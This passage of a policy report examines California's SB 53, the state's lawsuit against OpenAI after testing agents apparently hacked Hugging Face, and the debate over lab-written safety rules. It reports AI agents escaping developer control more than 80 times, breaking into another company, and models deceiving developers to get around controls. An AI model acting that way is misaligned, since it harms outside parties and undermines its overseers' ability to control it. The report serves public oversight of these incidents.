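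SB 53 did not apply to the attack on Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* by Pho (2026) reports that Wiener considered this a mistake. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents could therefore break into another company without the developer having to report it. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily.

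California used older laws instead. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September. His office then served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta sued the company in San Francisco on November 16.

The title of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with rights shared by a community, and lawyers have long used it against problems such as pollution. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight while failing to follow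 its own internal policies. He also argues that testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards endangers anyone who depends on an internet-connected computer.

If this argument succeeds, voluntary promises will have some legal force. A company that advertises a safety policy and ignores it could be liable for deception, even if the policy is not part of its SB 53 framework. But because liability would depend on breaking a promise, a company could also avoid it by promising less.

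According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants a court to order two OpenAI entities to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them, and pay $2,500 each per violation. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalty would be $400,000. A court could count misleading statements separately, which could make the penalty much larger, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more.

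The 80 incidents also show that legal power can uncover more than outside evaluation alone. METR examined one incident on terms it had agreed with OpenAI, while the state learned of dozens. Even so, the complaint accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

OpenAI's spokesperson objected that California's lawsuit singles out one company for a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company pointed to its technical reports, the independent investigation it had allowed, and its stronger safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations.

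Four days earlier, four nonprofits had also used the Unfair Competition Law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the companies' own warnings as evidence against them, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and a stock-market filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm. Such suits could make companies answer for risks they say they know about, but they also give company lawyers a reason to cut frank statements about risk from future safety reports.

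### A legal duty or a low standard

Supporters of the new laws think their main benefit is making companies keep doing what they had only promised to do. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it argued that without such a law, competition would give labs growing reasons to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. The record of system cards supports this. xAI released Grok 4 six weeks before its model card, and the only consequence was criticism. Under SB 53, a covered company that did the same would break the law. Unlike voluntary commitments, the law also applies to companies that don't care about their reputation for safety.

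Critics reply that the laws make the companies' own weak version of the practices the standard. A law that requires each company to follow its own framework demands little of a company whose framework is empty, so companies can reduce their legal risk by carefully limiting what they promise. CSIS describes the measures with the broadest support as a "minimum common denominator" and doubts that they are enough. It cites a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks.

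The critics also say that labs helped weaken the rules. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California lawmakers weakened SB 53 after technology companies lobbied them. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York lawmakers also dropped a similar requirement from their original bill after fierce opposition. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) found that late changes to SB 53 also narrowed its protection for whistleblowers. The protection mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who notices a danger while building a model may not qualify.

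Anthropic had also written a model law for legislators to use. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and found Anthropic's among the least demanding, and the only one without security measures such as protecting a model's weights.

The companies answer that they need flexible rules because testing methods go out of date quickly. CSIS accepts that a company can want flexibility without wanting less safety. Labs have also asked for some stricter rules. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI became the first major lab to ask California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, in August. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents.

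Granting that request would close a real gap, since it covers what happened at Hugging Face. It would also benefit OpenAI, which was already building such monitoring, by making its rivals bear the same expense. A rule can be good even if it serves the company that supports it, and Anthropic said when it abandoned the pause that it lacked a rule every lab must follow. A better test than self-interest is whether a company supports rules that would let someone else overrule it.

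The evidence favors the supporters on disclosure, because California now legally requires companies to publish a framework and a report on each model, so a company can't quietly stop. The critics seem right about consequences, since what a company must do about a dangerous model still depends mostly on what it wrote in its own framework. But the standard can rise. Illinois began with the same basic duties and has approved a bill, SB 315, that adds compulsory outside evaluation, which California had rejected.

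### Power to block a model

California already has this kind of power over driverless cars. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) contrasts the OpenAI suit with the state's treatment of Waymo in the same month. The motor vehicle department ordered Waymo's cars off freeways with immediate effect after a series of traffic violations, whereas the attorney general has to persuade a judge to restrict OpenAI's testing.

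Members of Congress were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill when OpenAI delayed Astra, according to the article posted by Representative Ted Lieu's office. The Trump administration, however, has mostly opposed new regulation. CSIS reports that a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and that the White House later asked Congress to override state laws the White House considers burdensome. After Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, officials considered requiring a government review before release, but the order they issued in June made the review voluntary.
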